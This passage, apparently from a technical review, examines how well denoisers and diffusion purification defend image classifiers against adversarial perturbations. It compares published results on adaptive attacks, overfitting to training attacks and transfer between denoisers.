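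A blur removes most of a perturbation's energy whether its spectrum is flat or mostly high-frequency, so the success of blurring doesn't show that the perturbations were mostly high-frequency.

The defence failed once the attack took the autoencoder into account. Gu and Rigazio treated the autoencoder and classifier as one network and computed new perturbations against it. The average distortion needed was between 0.038 and 0.051 with autoencoders trained on adversarial images, compared with 0.084 to 0.098 for the classifiers alone. Gu and Rigazio report the same weakness in autoencoders trained on Gaussian noise but give no numbers for them.

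So the autoencoder had made the system easier to attack, as well as failing to remove the new perturbations. Gu and Rigazio suggest that the autoencoder has blind spots of its own because it learned without regard to the classifier's task. The two-image example shows one way this can happen, since a denoiser with a gain above 1 in some direction enlarges perturbations in that direction before they reach the classifier.

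MNIST is also an easy case for a denoiser. A handwritten digit is a few bright strokes on a black background, so the image has little fine detail in which a perturbation could remain after denoising.

### Removing a known perturbation piece by piece

Denoising a photograph also damages the image, so it is hard to tell whether a wrong label comes from the leftover perturbation or from lost detail. Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, avoided this problem by assuming that the defender has the exact perturbation, so they could remove chosen parts of it and leave the image intact. They used 10,000 ImageNet images, ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and ResNet-152, which was 79% accurate on clean images.

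Setting a random half of an FGSM perturbation to zero in the pixel domain made almost no difference to accuracy at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. At 8/255, removing 80% raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%.

A simple calculation predicts this result quite well. In a linear model, a random fifth of an FGSM perturbation has a fifth of its effect, so what remains of the 8/255 perturbation should act like a complete one at 1.6/255. Niu and colleagues measured the undefended classifier's accuracy as 16.4% at 1/255 and 11% at 2/255, close to the 17% they found after removing the other four-fifths of the perturbation. The classifier is so sensitive that a fifth of a large perturbation is still a strong attack.

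They also split PGD perturbations into four wavelet bands, one for coarse variation and three for fine variation in different orientations, and deleted some of them:

| Bands removed from the perturbation | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency band only | 2% | 18% |
| Any single high-frequency band | 0% | 1–2% |
| All except the diagonal high-frequency band | 70% | 72% |

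Removing the low-frequency band helped more than removing any single high-frequency band. This is a problem for a Gaussian denoiser, because its gains are highest where images are strong, which is mostly in the low-frequency band. But the perturbation remained highly effective without its low frequencies, so a defence that removed only those would also fail.

The last row shows that the amount left over matters less than where it lies. If a perturbation's energy is spread evenly, the diagonal band holds about a quarter of it, slightly more than the fifth left by the pixel experiment. Yet accuracy was 70% in one case and 17% in the other. (The comparison is imperfect. One experiment used PGD and the other FGSM, whose perturbations are usually larger, and Niu and colleagues don't report the energy in each band.)

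The third test deleted part of the difference between an encoder's codes for the clean and adversarial images. Again, deleting a quarter of the difference did almost nothing against PGD. Deleting 75% raised accuracy to about 48%, which is still about 30 percentage points below accuracy on clean images. In all three domains, a denoiser can remove most of a perturbation and still leave the classifier making many errors.

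### When an off-the-shelf model holds up

Evidence from a different task is more encouraging for denoising. Some tools protect pictures from misuse by image generators by adding small computed perturbations. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) removed such perturbations with general-purpose models that had not been trained on them, including the diffusion model SDXL.

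The paper also tested the equivalent of an adaptive attack by including SDXL when computing the protective perturbation. With the tool UnGANable, the protection survived denoising in only 17% of the images. With SIREN, another tool, the detection rate for protected images still fell from 99% to zero.

This shows that including a denoiser in the computation doesn't guarantee success. But the UnGANable test used only 17 images, and the paper reports that adding SDXL destabilised the optimisation, so the method may have missed stronger perturbations. Protecting a picture is also harder than changing one label, and image-to-image diffusion models, unlike plain denoisers, normally add their own noise before removing any.

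### Perturbations aimed at the denoiser

An attacker can also target the denoiser directly, by searching for the perturbation that most increases its pixel error. Yan, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Image Denoising* (2022), after training DnCNN, a widely used convolutional denoiser, on Gaussian noise. They required each perturbation to have a mean of zero, because a uniform change of brightness isn't noise. They also started from images with weaker Gaussian noise than the comparison images, so that noise and perturbation together stayed within the comparison images' noise level.

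On Set12, a standard set of twelve greyscale test images, DnCNN reached a PSNR of 32.78 dB on Gaussian noise with σ = 15/255 and 32.81 dB on uniform noise of the same strength. Under attack it reached 26.25 dB. The noisy input has a PSNR of about 24.6 dB at this noise level, so DnCNN removed roughly 85% of the energy of the Gaussian noise but at most about 31% of that of the attacked noise. On the larger Set68, PSNR fell from 31.68 dB on Gaussian noise to 26.08 dB under attack.

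DnCNN had trained only on Gaussian noise, yet it had no difficulty with uniform noise, whose values are distributed differently. The damage from adversarial perturbations therefore came from how the changes were arranged, as it does with classifiers.

Ning, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack*, ran a similar test on several denoisers, called Denoising-PGD. They changed each value of an already noisy image by at most 0.012, about an eighth of the noise's standard deviation of 25/255. A DnCNN trained for that one noise level lost about 0.8 to 0.9 dB. DnCNN-B, a blind version that handles many noise levels without being told which one applies, lost 4.0 to 4.5 dB and left visible noise in its output. One plausible reason is that a blind denoiser has to estimate the noise level from the image, and a perturbation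 can lower that estimate, which raises the gains given by the Wiener formula.

Attacks on denoisers may matter less for a defended classifier than these numbers suggest. A defence usually receives a clean image plus δ, without added noise, and Denoising-PGD had little effect when Ning and colleagues started from clean images. But even a small pixel error left after denoising can change the label if it is in the right direction.

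### Why the perturbations transfer

Perturbations computed against DnCNN also worked on other denoisers. They reduced the performance of the convolutional FFDNet by 0.7 dB and that of DPIR, which combines a neural denoiser with a classical optimisation method, by 0.9 dB. According to the 2023 paper, current denoisers share almost the same set of adversarial images.

However, its own results varied between denoisers. Perturbations computed against the blind DnCNN-B lowered the PSNR of another blind denoiser by 2.6 dB, but lowered the PSNR of non-blind ones by at most 0.15 dB. FFDNet did slightly better on these perturbations than on ordinary noise.

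Ning, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Transferability in Deep Denoising Models*, ruled out two explanations for why adversarial perturbations transfer between denoisers, which left the Gaussian noise that all the denoisers had learned to remove. Similar architectures could not explain the transfer, because perturbations made for DnCNN also lowered the performance of SwinIR, a transformer, by 1.0 dB on average. Nor could similar training images, because perturbations still transferred in both directions between a DnCNN trained on pictures of animals and one trained on landscapes.

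Their explanation uses the typical set, a small region that contains nearly every draw from a distribution when the number of dimensions is large. For Gaussian noise with n values, it is a thin shell around the origin. For any small tolerance t and large enough n, a draw η almost certainly satisfies

nσ²(1 − 2t) < ‖η‖₂² < nσ²(1 + 2t)

High-dimensional Gaussian noise of a fixed variance has nearly constant length, so the noisy images lie close to a spherical shell around the clean image. A denoiser trained on this noise gets almost no examples from off the shell. A perturbation moves an image off the shell most directly when it points in the same direction as the noise already in the image, and the tested denoisers also performed worst in this direction.

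Even a small perturbation can lengthen the noise by much more than its normal random variation. In a patch of 50 × 50 pixels, the length of Gaussian noise varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of only about 1.4%. For noise with σ = 25/255, shifting each value by 0.012 in the direction of its sign makes the noise about 10% longer, or seven standard deviations.

But leaving the shell cannot be the whole explanation. In the 2023 paper's control experiment, the denoisers worked normally on images with ordinary Gaussian noise at the same level as the attacked images. Blind denoisers were the most vulnerable, even though they train on many noise levels and therefore on many shells. By elimination, shared training noise is still a good candidate for the cause of transfer, but the length of the noise may not be the reason.

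In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Thomas and colleagues (2025) made four recent speech denoisers output unintelligible sound by adding noise that people could not hear. The perturbations did not transfer to other denoisers, even ones with the same architecture. Speech denoisers usually learn from recordings of real background noise. The result is therefore consistent with the idea that perturbations transfer between image denoisers because those denoisers share Gaussian training noise, though sound and images differ in many other ways. Adding Gaussian noise to the attacked speech was a moderately effective defence, but Schwarzer and colleagues caution that adaptive attacks might defeat it.

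### Classical denoisers and joint training

BM3D, a classical method that finds similar patches within an image and filters them together, resisted these perturbations better than the neural denoisers. On two test images, perturbations computed against DnCNN lowered BM3D's PSNR by only 0.06 and 0.22 dB. Ning and colleagues did not compute any perturbations against BM3D, so these results measure how well perturbations transfer to it, not its worst case. Its resistance may simply mean that it makes different mistakes from a neural network.

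Training a denoiser on both random and adversarial noise gives a more direct improvement. The loss that Yan and colleagues used for this, in what they call hybrid adversarial training, has two parts:

(1/(1 + α)) · ‖D(y) − x‖₂² + (α/(1 + α)) · ‖D(y) − D(y′)‖₂²

Here x is the clean image, y is the image with Gaussian noise, and y′ is the same noisy image with an adversarial perturbation added. The first part of the training objective rewards ordinary denoising, and the second rewards similar outputs for y and y′. α sets the balance between the two parts. If α is very large, the easiest solution is to return the same picture for every input.

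On Set68, hybrid training raised PSNR under attack from 26.08 to 27.34 dB and lowered it on Gaussian noise from 31.68 to 31.36 dB. It therefore recovered less than a quarter of the 5.6 dB that the ordinary denoiser lost under attack. In 2023, Ning and colleagues reported a much better result from training on an equal mixture of Gaussian and adversarial images, which cut the loss from 0.8 to 0.1 dB. However, their perturbations were weaker, and it is unclear whether they recomputed them against the retrained denoiser. In 2024, they proposed training instead on random noise from outside the typical set, and reported better robustness and slightly better ordinary denoising.

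These gains are in pixel error, so they don't measure how many correct labels such a denoiser would preserve in front of a classifier. They do extend to real camera noise. On SIDD, a collection of noisy smartphone photographs, Yan and colleagues' denoiser reached 33.44 dB after hybrid training, compared with 27.20 dB after training on Gaussian noise alone. A denoiser trained on real pairs of noisy and clean photographs reached 33.50 dB.

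## Denoisers trained on adversarial perturbations, and how they overfit

Training a denoiser on adversarial images instead of Gaussian noise improved the defence on MNIST. Gu and Rigazio's autoencoders left error rates of only 2% to 3% there when the perturbations came from the classifier used in training, but photographs were harder to denoise this way.

Liao and colleagues perturbed each of 30,000 ImageNet training images in seven ways, which gave 210,000 adversarial images. Four of the seven sets came from FGSM, computed on Inception V3, on each of two other networks, and on all three together. The other three sets came from an iterative version of FGSM with two, four or eight steps, computed on all three networks together. The perturbation budget for each image was a random whole number from 1 to 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

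Their denoiser was a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image in stages to a coarse grid and then expands it again. At each scale, a direct connection carries fine detail from the shrinking half to the expanding half, bypassing the coarse grid. An autoencoder without these connections lost so much detail that accuracy on clean images fell from 76.7% to 58.3%.

They trained the U-Net with two different kinds of loss. For a clean image x and a denoised image x̂, the pixel-guided denoiser minimises

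‖x̂ − x‖₁

and the output-guided denoiser minimises

‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖₁

where f gives the classifier's scores for all classes, before it turns them into probabilities. Training leaves the classifier unchanged and needs no labels, because the classifier's own scores for the clean image serve as the target.

The tests used 10,000 new images and attacks that ignored the denoiser. Some attacks used the same networks as in training, and others used Inception V4, which had played no part in it. At a budget of 16, accuracy was as follows:

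| Defence | Clean images | Attacks from familiar networks | Attacks from Inception V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Autoencoder trained on pixel error | 58.3% | 36.7% | 48.8% |
| Pixel-guided denoiser | 75.3% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| Pixel-guided denoiser, correction doubled | 73.7% | 50.8% | 67.4% |
| Output-guided denoiser | 76.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |
| Adversarially trained Inception V3, no denoiser | 76.9% | 58.0% | 62.0% |

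### Error amplification

On attacks from familiar networks, the pixel-guided denoiser cut the mean pixel error by more than 60%, from 0.0437 to 0.0164 on the 0–1 scale, but accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%.

The same denoiser changed clean images by 0.0150 on average, almost as much as the remaining error, but this lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. The autoencoder left more than twice the error, 0.0360, but accuracy was much higher at 36.7%. Pixel error is therefore a very poor guide to accuracy here, because it doesn't measure whether the classifier is sensitive to the direction of the error.

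Liao and colleagues followed the leftover perturbation through the classifier. For a perturbed image x′ and layer l, they measured the relative change in the layer's output:

E(l) = ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

They averaged this over 30 images attacked at a budget of 16. After pixel-guided denoising, the change was small at the input but grew from layer to layer. At the top layer it was far larger than the change caused by Gaussian noise, and close to the change caused by the original attack. They call this growth error amplification.

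The attack selects perturbations for their effect on the final layer, which helps explain the growth. The failure is also unsurprising given the undefended classifier's results. Inception V3 was 14.5% accurate at a budget of 4 and 14.4% at a budget of 16, so there is little reason to expect that shrinking a perturbation of 16 to a third or a quarter of its size would help much. In Niu and colleagues' experiments, removing most of a known perturbation also barely helped.

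Liao and colleagues plotted the pixel-guided denoiser's correction against the true perturbation and found that it was also systematically too small, as happens when a denoiser cannot reliably distinguish noise from image. Doubling the correction raised accuracy from 13.8% to 50.8%, closing about two thirds of the gap to the output-guided denoiser. Incomplete removal therefore explains much of the failure, but not all.

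Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019), in *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, later found a similar mismatch between pixel error and accuracy. They trained a U-Net and a related network, FusionNet, on five sets of adversarial images from TinyImageNet. They computed all the perturbations on a ResNet-18 and tested five other classifiers, each more than 99% accurate on the clean images. For one of the stronger attacks, the U-Net removed 64% of the squared pixel error, and accuracy rose from 41.1% to 71.1% for a ResNet-50 and from 32.2% to 48.8% for VGG-19. The denoisers had trained on all five kinds of attack, so unfamiliar attacks don't explain the incomplete recovery.

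Yoon and colleagues' layer measurements are less clear. In most of the classifiers, the Euclidean distance between clean and denoised features stayed small until it jumped in the final layer. But they divided the distance by the number of values in the layer, whereas Liao and colleagues divided it by the size of the clean features. Large scores in the final layer can therefore produce a jump on their own. The cosine distance, which ignores scale, mostly fell in that layer.

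### A denoiser that adds noise

The output-guided denoiser fixed most of the errors without restoring the original pixels. Its images had more pixel noise than the adversarial images it started from. Its corrections tended to overshoot the true perturbation and varied widely around the fitted line.

This follows from the loss, which depends on the image only through the classifier's scores. A pixel change that leaves those scores unchanged does not affect the loss, and one that moves them back towards their clean values lowers it. The denoiser therefore works more like an attack in reverse, partly removing the perturbation and partly adding a counter-perturbation of its own. Liao and colleagues recognised this when they called it an "anti-adversarial transformer".

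A denoiser can protect classifiers other than the one that guided its training. With the denoiser guided by Inception V3, a ResNet reached 71.7% accuracy on the familiar attacks at a budget of 16, compared with 72.9% with a denoiser guided by the ResNet itself. Liao and colleagues also trained a denoiser on 750 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 250, where accuracy was 65.7%, against 15.3% without a defence.

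A version of this defence also won a 2017 contest at the NIPS machine learning conference, where the organisers tested defences from 107 teams against attacks that teams had submitted. The output-guided approach evidently coped with many perturbations that its designers had not computed.

The output-guided denoiser's advantage was smaller against stronger attacks from other networks. In a supplementary test, Liao and colleagues computed perturbations on five networks together. Against one-step perturbations at a budget of 16, the denoiser reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 50.2% for an adversarially trained Inception V3. Against eight-step perturbations, the denoiser reached 59.4% and the Inception V3 59.3%.

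### An attack on the whole system

Athalye and Carlini, in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested the output-guided denoiser with an adaptive attack, applying standard PGD to the denoiser and classifier as one network. At a budget of 4/255, a quarter of the largest budget in Liao and colleagues' tests, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0%. The attack also made the system output a chosen target class with a 100% success rate.

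The denoiser is a differentiable network with no randomness, so existing techniques were enough for the attack. Accuracy had been 75.2% against familiar oblivious attacks with the same perturbation budget.

An adaptive attack is optimised to find inputs that the denoiser itself handles badly, so this collapse isn't evidence that the denoiser had overfitted to its training attacks. A test for overfitting instead uses attacks that are computed without the denoiser and differ from those in the training set. Success in one test is therefore weak evidence of success in the other.

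Adding a denoiser can make a classifier less robust to an adaptive attack. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, put several denoisers in front of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers and found that robust accuracy could fall below that of the classifier alone. In one of their examples, the denoiser enlarged the perturbation, increasing the average distance from the clean images from 7.51 to 18.68. Training the denoisers on perturbations computed against the full system reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

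### Where overfitting can come from

A denoiser overfits when it learns features of its training perturbations that other harmful perturbations don't share. Training on a small range of attacks makes this more likely. Liao and colleagues generated all seven of their training sets from gradient signs computed on the same three networks, and named a better choice of training attacks as future work.

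Training a denoiser on perturbations from only a few source networks could plausibly cause overfitting too, but the evidence is mixed. In *DISCO*, Ho and Vasconcelos (2022) trained a denoiser on perturbations computed against a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Under an oblivious AutoAttack, accuracy with this denoiser was 86.3% for a VGG16 classifier but only 76.0% for the ResNet-18. If the denoiser had overfitted to the ResNet-18, accuracy should have been higher with that network.

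Fixing the budget is riskier. In *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* (2021), an output-guided denoiser trained on PGD perturbations of MNIST digits with a budget of 0.3 had an error rate of 1.9% at that budget, but 75.8% at a budget of 0.4. The paper's own denoiser, trained on the same attacks, had an error rate of only 15.3% at 0.4, so the larger perturbations had not destroyed the digits. Liao and colleagues varied the budget from 1 to 16 in their main experiments but fixed it at 16 for the contest.

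Regular step sizes leave another recognisable trace. The iterative attacks in Liao and colleagues' contest training set mostly divided the budget equally among the steps. With two steps, each pixel value can change only by −ε, 0 or +ε, apart from clipping and zero gradients. With four steps there are five possible changes, spaced ε/2 apart. A denoiser could learn to rely on these few values, which would not help against an attack whose changes fall between them. None of these papers tests whether denoisers do this.

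One-step perturbations can also reveal the correct label, which is known as label leakage. FGSM often uses the correct label to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel's value, so the perturbation contains information about that label. A model trained on such images can learn to predict the label from the perturbation instead of from the picture.

Liao and colleagues' results contain a possible sign of this. They also trained a denoiser directly on the classification loss, using the correct labels. It gave 74.9% accuracy on clean images but 76.2% on images with one-step perturbations from Inception V3, a network used in training, at a budget of 4. On the same kind of perturbation from Inception V4, which was not used in training, accuracy was 74.8%. The differences are small, but an attack should not make images easier to classify, and here only the perturbations from the training network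 did.

### Reading the class from the perturbation alone

In the two-class linear model, every image in a class gets the same sign perturbation. Anyone who sees only the perturbations can therefore sort them perfectly by class, even if the images themselves are hard to tell apart.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for a network with two layers. Its score is f(x) = aᵀσ(Wx), where W and a hold random weights and σ sets negative values to zero. With the two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a one-step perturbation has the form

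r = −c · y · ∇f(x)

where c is a positive number that depends on the image. The gradient ∇f(x) equals WᵀDa, where D keeps the hidden units that are active for this image and sets the others to zero. Taking v = −Wᵀa as a fixed direction gives

y(v · r) = c · (Wᵀa) · (WᵀDa)

About half of the units are active for any image, so WᵀDa always has a large component along Wᵀa. In a simplified version of the calculation, their inner product has mean 1/2 and variance about 5/(4m) + 1/d, for m hidden units and d pixel values. In a wide network with large images, the product is therefore positive for every image with high probability. A plane then separates all the perturbations for one class from all those for the other. The proof also covers networks whose weights moved only slightly from their random starting values during training.

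The proof does not cover fully trained networks, so Zhang and colleagues tested them experimentally. They trained linear classifiers to predict the label of a CIFAR-10 image from its perturbation alone. When a ResNet-18 was trained with a very small learning rate, the linear classifier fitted the perturbations perfectly and also did well on perturbations of new images. With a normal learning rate, the fit was imperfect, but the perturbations were still easier to classify than the images. This also held for PGD, and using 5, 10 or 100 steps made little difference.

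This is good evidence that a shortcut exists, but it doesn't show that denoisers use it. A denoiser receives the image and the perturbation added together, and has to separate them before it can get any information from the perturbation. The paper proves that the perturbed images are linearly separable only when the number of pixel values per image is much larger than the number of images, but CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values per image and 50,000 training images. A pixel-guided denoiser also gains nothing directly from knowing the label, though it could benefit indirectly, because perturbations that are easy to sort by class are also easier to predict and subtract.

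### Training on some attacks and testing on others

The DISCO denoiser is useful for studying generalisation because it does very well on the kind of attack it was trained on. It predicts each clean pixel from features of the pixel's neighbourhood. Ho and Vasconcelos trained it with a pixel loss on 50,000 pairs of clean and adversarial images per dataset, using PGD with a budget of 8/255 to make all the adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.3% on clean images and 85.6% under an oblivious AutoAttack, which includes PGD. So a pixel loss doesn't always fail as badly as it did in Liao and colleagues' experiments. The two studies differ in dataset, network and training attacks, and it is unclear which difference matters most.

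Ho and Vasconcelos then tested DISCO on ten attacks with the same budget on CIFAR-100. The table compares some of the results with those of an adversarially trained classifier with the same architecture:

| Attack at 8/255 | DISCO | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, as in DISCO's training | 74.5% | 36.1% |
| PGD with automatic step sizes | 77.3% | 35.6% |
| One step from a random starting point | 64.3% | 41.5% |
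| One step (FGSM) | 50.4% | 38.6% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 44.1% | 37.3% |

The two columns aren't a fair comparison of overall robustness, because the attacks on DISCO didn't take the denoiser into account, whereas an attack on an adversarially trained classifier targets the complete defence. The variation within each column is more informative. DISCO's accuracy is 30 percentage points lower under the momentum attack than under PGD, while the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy hardly changes.

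FGSM is normally a weaker attack than PGD, so DISCO's 50.4% is a clear sign that it had adapted to PGD. One likely reason is that FGSM perturbations usually have a larger ℓ2 norm than PGD's. Momentum should also increase the norm, because it keeps the steps pointing the same way, which pushes more values to the limit. DISCO remained accurate against small perturbations of an unfamiliar type. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 88.5% under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, less than a third of the largest norm its training perturbations could have. Together with the MNIST result, this suggests that denoisers do worse against perturbations larger than those in training than against smaller ones.

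The choice of training attack also mattered. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, DISCO reached 84.9% accuracy after training on another iterative attack, but only 77.1% after training on FGSM. Training on FGSM perturbations of CIFAR-100 images gave 86.2%, and Ho and Vasconcelos don't explain why.

An adversarially trained classifier can also fail against unfamiliar attacks. Its steady results in the table are for a single norm. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that when the norm changes, such classifiers defend well only against the attacks they trained on, while defences based on diffusion models generalise better.

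### Removing what attacks have in common

*Attack-Invariant Features* tries to prevent overfitting by hiding the identity of the attack. An encoder turns the adversarial image into features, and a second network learns to identify the attack from them. The encoder learns to make this identification impossible and to give the features from every attack a similar, roughly Gaussian distribution. A decoder then rebuilds the clean image.

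The method was trained on two kinds of PGD attack, one aimed at a chosen class and one at any wrong class. On MNIST, its error rate under an attack not used in training, which changes only selected pixels, was 16.8%, compared with 50.6% for the output-guided denoiser. Under perturbations that shift parts of the image rather than change pixel values independently, its error rate was 9.1%, compared with 21.3% for the output-guided denoiser.

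The improvement was smaller on CIFAR-10. Against PGD at 8/255, the kind of attack used in training, the new denoiser had an error rate of 38.7%, compared with 39.4% for the output-guided denoiser. At a larger budget of 0.05, the gap widened, with error rates of 49.5% and 58.0% respectively.

Better generalisation did not bring robustness to adaptive attacks. On MNIST, targeted PGD caused errors on 1.3% of images when computed against the classifier alone, but the error rate was 58.5% when it was computed against the denoiser and classifier together. DISCO's accuracy also drops, though by less. With a VGG16 classifier on CIFAR-10, a single copy of DISCO gave 86.3% accuracy under the oblivious AutoAttack, while two copies in a row gave 52% and five gave 57.8% under BPDA, an adaptive attack. BPDA can replace the defence's exact gradient with an approximation. DISCO is differentiable, so an attack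 using the exact gradient might do more damage.

### Higher accuracy under attack than without one

Some denoisers do better on attacked images than on clean ones. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, tested DISCO and their own denoiser, MAEP, which also learns to fill in hidden parts of the image. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with DISCO was 69.8% on clean images and 76.9% under an oblivious AutoAttack. With MAEP it was 73.7% and 76.2%. (Ho and Vasconcelos had reported only 67.9% for DISCO under AutoAttack on this dataset, so its exact advantage is uncertain.)

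Chen and Lu suggest that these denoisers mainly learn to map adversarial images to clean ones. A clean image looks almost the same as its adversarial version, so the denoiser applies roughly the same correction, −δ, to both. To estimate how much this lowers accuracy on clean images, they subtracted PGD perturbations from clean CIFAR-10 training images and classified the results with an undefended ResNet-18. Accuracy was 89.9%, about five percentage points lower than their figure for perfectly cleaned images.

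These denoisers seem to depend less on the dataset than on the attack. DISCO gave 69.2% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-100 images when trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.9% when trained on CIFAR-100. MAEP lost little accuracy even on full-size ImageNet photographs. At a budget of 4/255, it gave 70.6% when trained on CIFAR-10 and 73.9% when trained on ImageNet. These results show that the learned correction transfers between kinds of image, but all the tests used oblivious attacks, so they don't show whether it withstands an attacker who knows about it.

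### Cameras cause the same problem

Ordinary denoisers also overfit to their training noise and struggle with noise from unfamiliar cameras. In *Robust Image Denoising through Adversarial Frequency Mixup* (2024), Ryou, Ha and colleagues trained denoisers on SIDD, a collection of noisy smartphone photographs, and tested them on five other collections. Restormer, a large transformer, scored 40.02 dB on SIDD and averaged 38.17 dB on the others. DnCNN, trained with their method, scored 38.35 dB on SIDD but averaged 38.56 dB on the others, although it had less than a thirtieth as many parameters as Restormer.

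Their method creates new noise from real noise by blending a noisy photograph with its denoised version in different proportions at different frequencies. A small network chooses the proportions that make the result hardest to denoise. This raised DnCNN's average on the unfamiliar collections by 0.75 dB, about twice the 0.36 dB gain from random proportions.

Training DnCNN on PGD perturbations instead lowered its average on the unfamiliar collections from 37.81 to 37.18 dB. Adversarial training greatly improved Yan and colleagues' results on SIDD, but they compared it with a denoiser trained only on Gaussian noise, whereas Ryou and colleagues started with one already trained on real camera noise. Adversarial perturbations may therefore be a useful addition to Gaussian noise but a poor substitute for the noise of other cameras. Ryou and colleagues suspect that PGD perturbations are too artificial,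 while their own blends keep the character of real noise.

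## Adding Gaussian noise before denoising: diffusion purification

A Gaussian denoiser isn't trained on adversarial images, but adding Gaussian noise to such an image brings it much closer to the denoiser's training data. The denoiser then receives x + δ + η, where η is the added noise. With σ = 0.25 on a CIFAR-10 image, η has a length of about 13.9, while a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has a length of 1.74. The two are nearly at right angles, so their sum is only about 0.8% longer than the noise alone, which is less than the noise's length varies from draw to draw.

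Adding Gaussian noise makes the input look more like the denoiser's training data, but this does not by itself remove the adversarial perturbation. If x is the clean image, δ the perturbation and η the added noise, a linear denoiser H turns x + δ + η into Hx + Hδ + Hη. The leftover perturbation Hδ is the same with or without the noise, so any benefit must come from how a non-linear denoiser responds.

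The earlier example with two possible clean images, 4σ apart, shows one such benefit. Without added noise, the denoiser multiplied a small change in the input by 4 at the midpoint and by about 0.005 near either image. With fresh noise of standard deviation σ added to the input, a small change is multiplied by about 1.5 at the midpoint and 0.3 near either image, averaged over the noise. A small step across the midpoint therefore changes the average output less, but more of a small change near a clean image remains after denoising.

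### DiffPure step by step

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, a defence built on this idea. It uses a ready-made diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove Gaussian noise at many levels. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needs training on adversarial images.

The first step adds noise. Time t runs from 0, where the image is intact, to 1, where almost only noise remains. DiffPure stops at an early time t* and computes

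x(t*) = √α(t*) · (x + δ) + √(1 − α(t*)) · η

where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and α(t) falls from 1 towards 0 according to a fixed schedule. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly used t* = 0.1. On the usual schedule α is then about 0.90, so the formula multiplies the image by 0.95 and the noise by 0.32. Diffusion models normally scale pixel values to run from −1 to 1. Converted to the 0–1 scale, this is the same as adding noise with σ of about 0.17 to the original image. Their ImageNet setting, t* = 0.15, corresponds to about 0.26.

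The second step runs the diffusion model backwards from t* to 0. In a common version with numbered steps k, each step computes

xₖ₋₁ = (xₖ − βₖ · η̂ / √(1 − αₖ)) / √(1 − βₖ) + √βₖ · z

Here η̂ is the network's estimate of the noise in xₖ, βₖ is the small amount of noise for this step, and z is fresh Gaussian noise. Each step removes a little of the estimated noise and adds a smaller amount of new noise. Starting from t* = 0.1, DiffPure takes about 100 steps. The unchanged classifier then labels the result.

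A denoiser trained on squared error produces an averaged output, which is often blurry. Because of the fresh noise, the reverse process instead draws one plausible image at random. This image is sharper, but some of its detail is invented.

Nie and colleagues support the method with two theorems. The first proves that the distributions of noised clean images and noised adversarial images become more alike as t grows. This is true of any two distributions, because adding the same kind of noise to both can only make them harder to tell apart, and the theorem doesn't establish how alike they are at a usable t*. The second bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one by the length of δ plus two positive terms that grow with t*. At t* = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the first of those terms is already more than seven times the length of a full 8/255 perturbation, so the bound can't establish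 that purification moves the image closer to the original.

### Does the noise drown the perturbation?

Pei and colleagues describe diffusion purification as an attempt to "drown" adversarial perturbations in noise. The description fits at the level of individual pixels, since with σ = 0.25 the noise in each value is typically eight times larger than a change of 8/255.

It fits much less well along the direction of the perturbation. The following calculation does not come from any of the papers. In any one fixed direction, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of just σ, or 0.25, however many pixels the image has. The perturbation has its whole length of 1.74 in its own direction. Measured along δ, noised copies of the clean image and noised copies of the adversarial image therefore form two bell curves whose centres are

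‖δ‖₂ / σ = 1.74 / 0.25 ≈ 7

standard deviations apart. Someone who knew x and δ could tell the two kinds of copy apart by checking which side of the halfway point they fell on, and would be wrong about once in 4,000 tries. At the lower noise level that DiffPure uses on CIFAR-10, the separation is about ten standard deviations. (These figures assume that every value changes by the full 8/255. PGD perturbations with an average length of 1.08, which a 2025 study measured at this budget, would give about four and six.)

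Larger images widen the separation, because a perturbation with the same ℓ∞ budget can be longer when there are more pixels. On a 224 × 224 colour image, changes of 4/255 can produce a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 6.1, which is more than 20 standard deviations of the noise at σ = 0.26.

A denoiser has no access to δ, so it can't run this test. The classifier has no access to δ either, but the attack chose δ to lie in a direction where the classifier is sensitive. In the linear model with random weights, a sign perturbation shifts the score by 44 noise standard deviations when σ is 8/255, and still by 5.5 when σ is 0.25. The noise alone therefore leaves most of the attack's effect, which the denoiser has to remove.

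How well added Gaussian noise hides a perturbation depends on the perturbation's ℓ2 norm, not its frequency spectrum. The noise has the same variance in every direction, and the Fourier transform preserves lengths up to a constant. A smooth perturbation and a fine-grained one with the same ℓ2 norm therefore need the same amount of noise to hide them.

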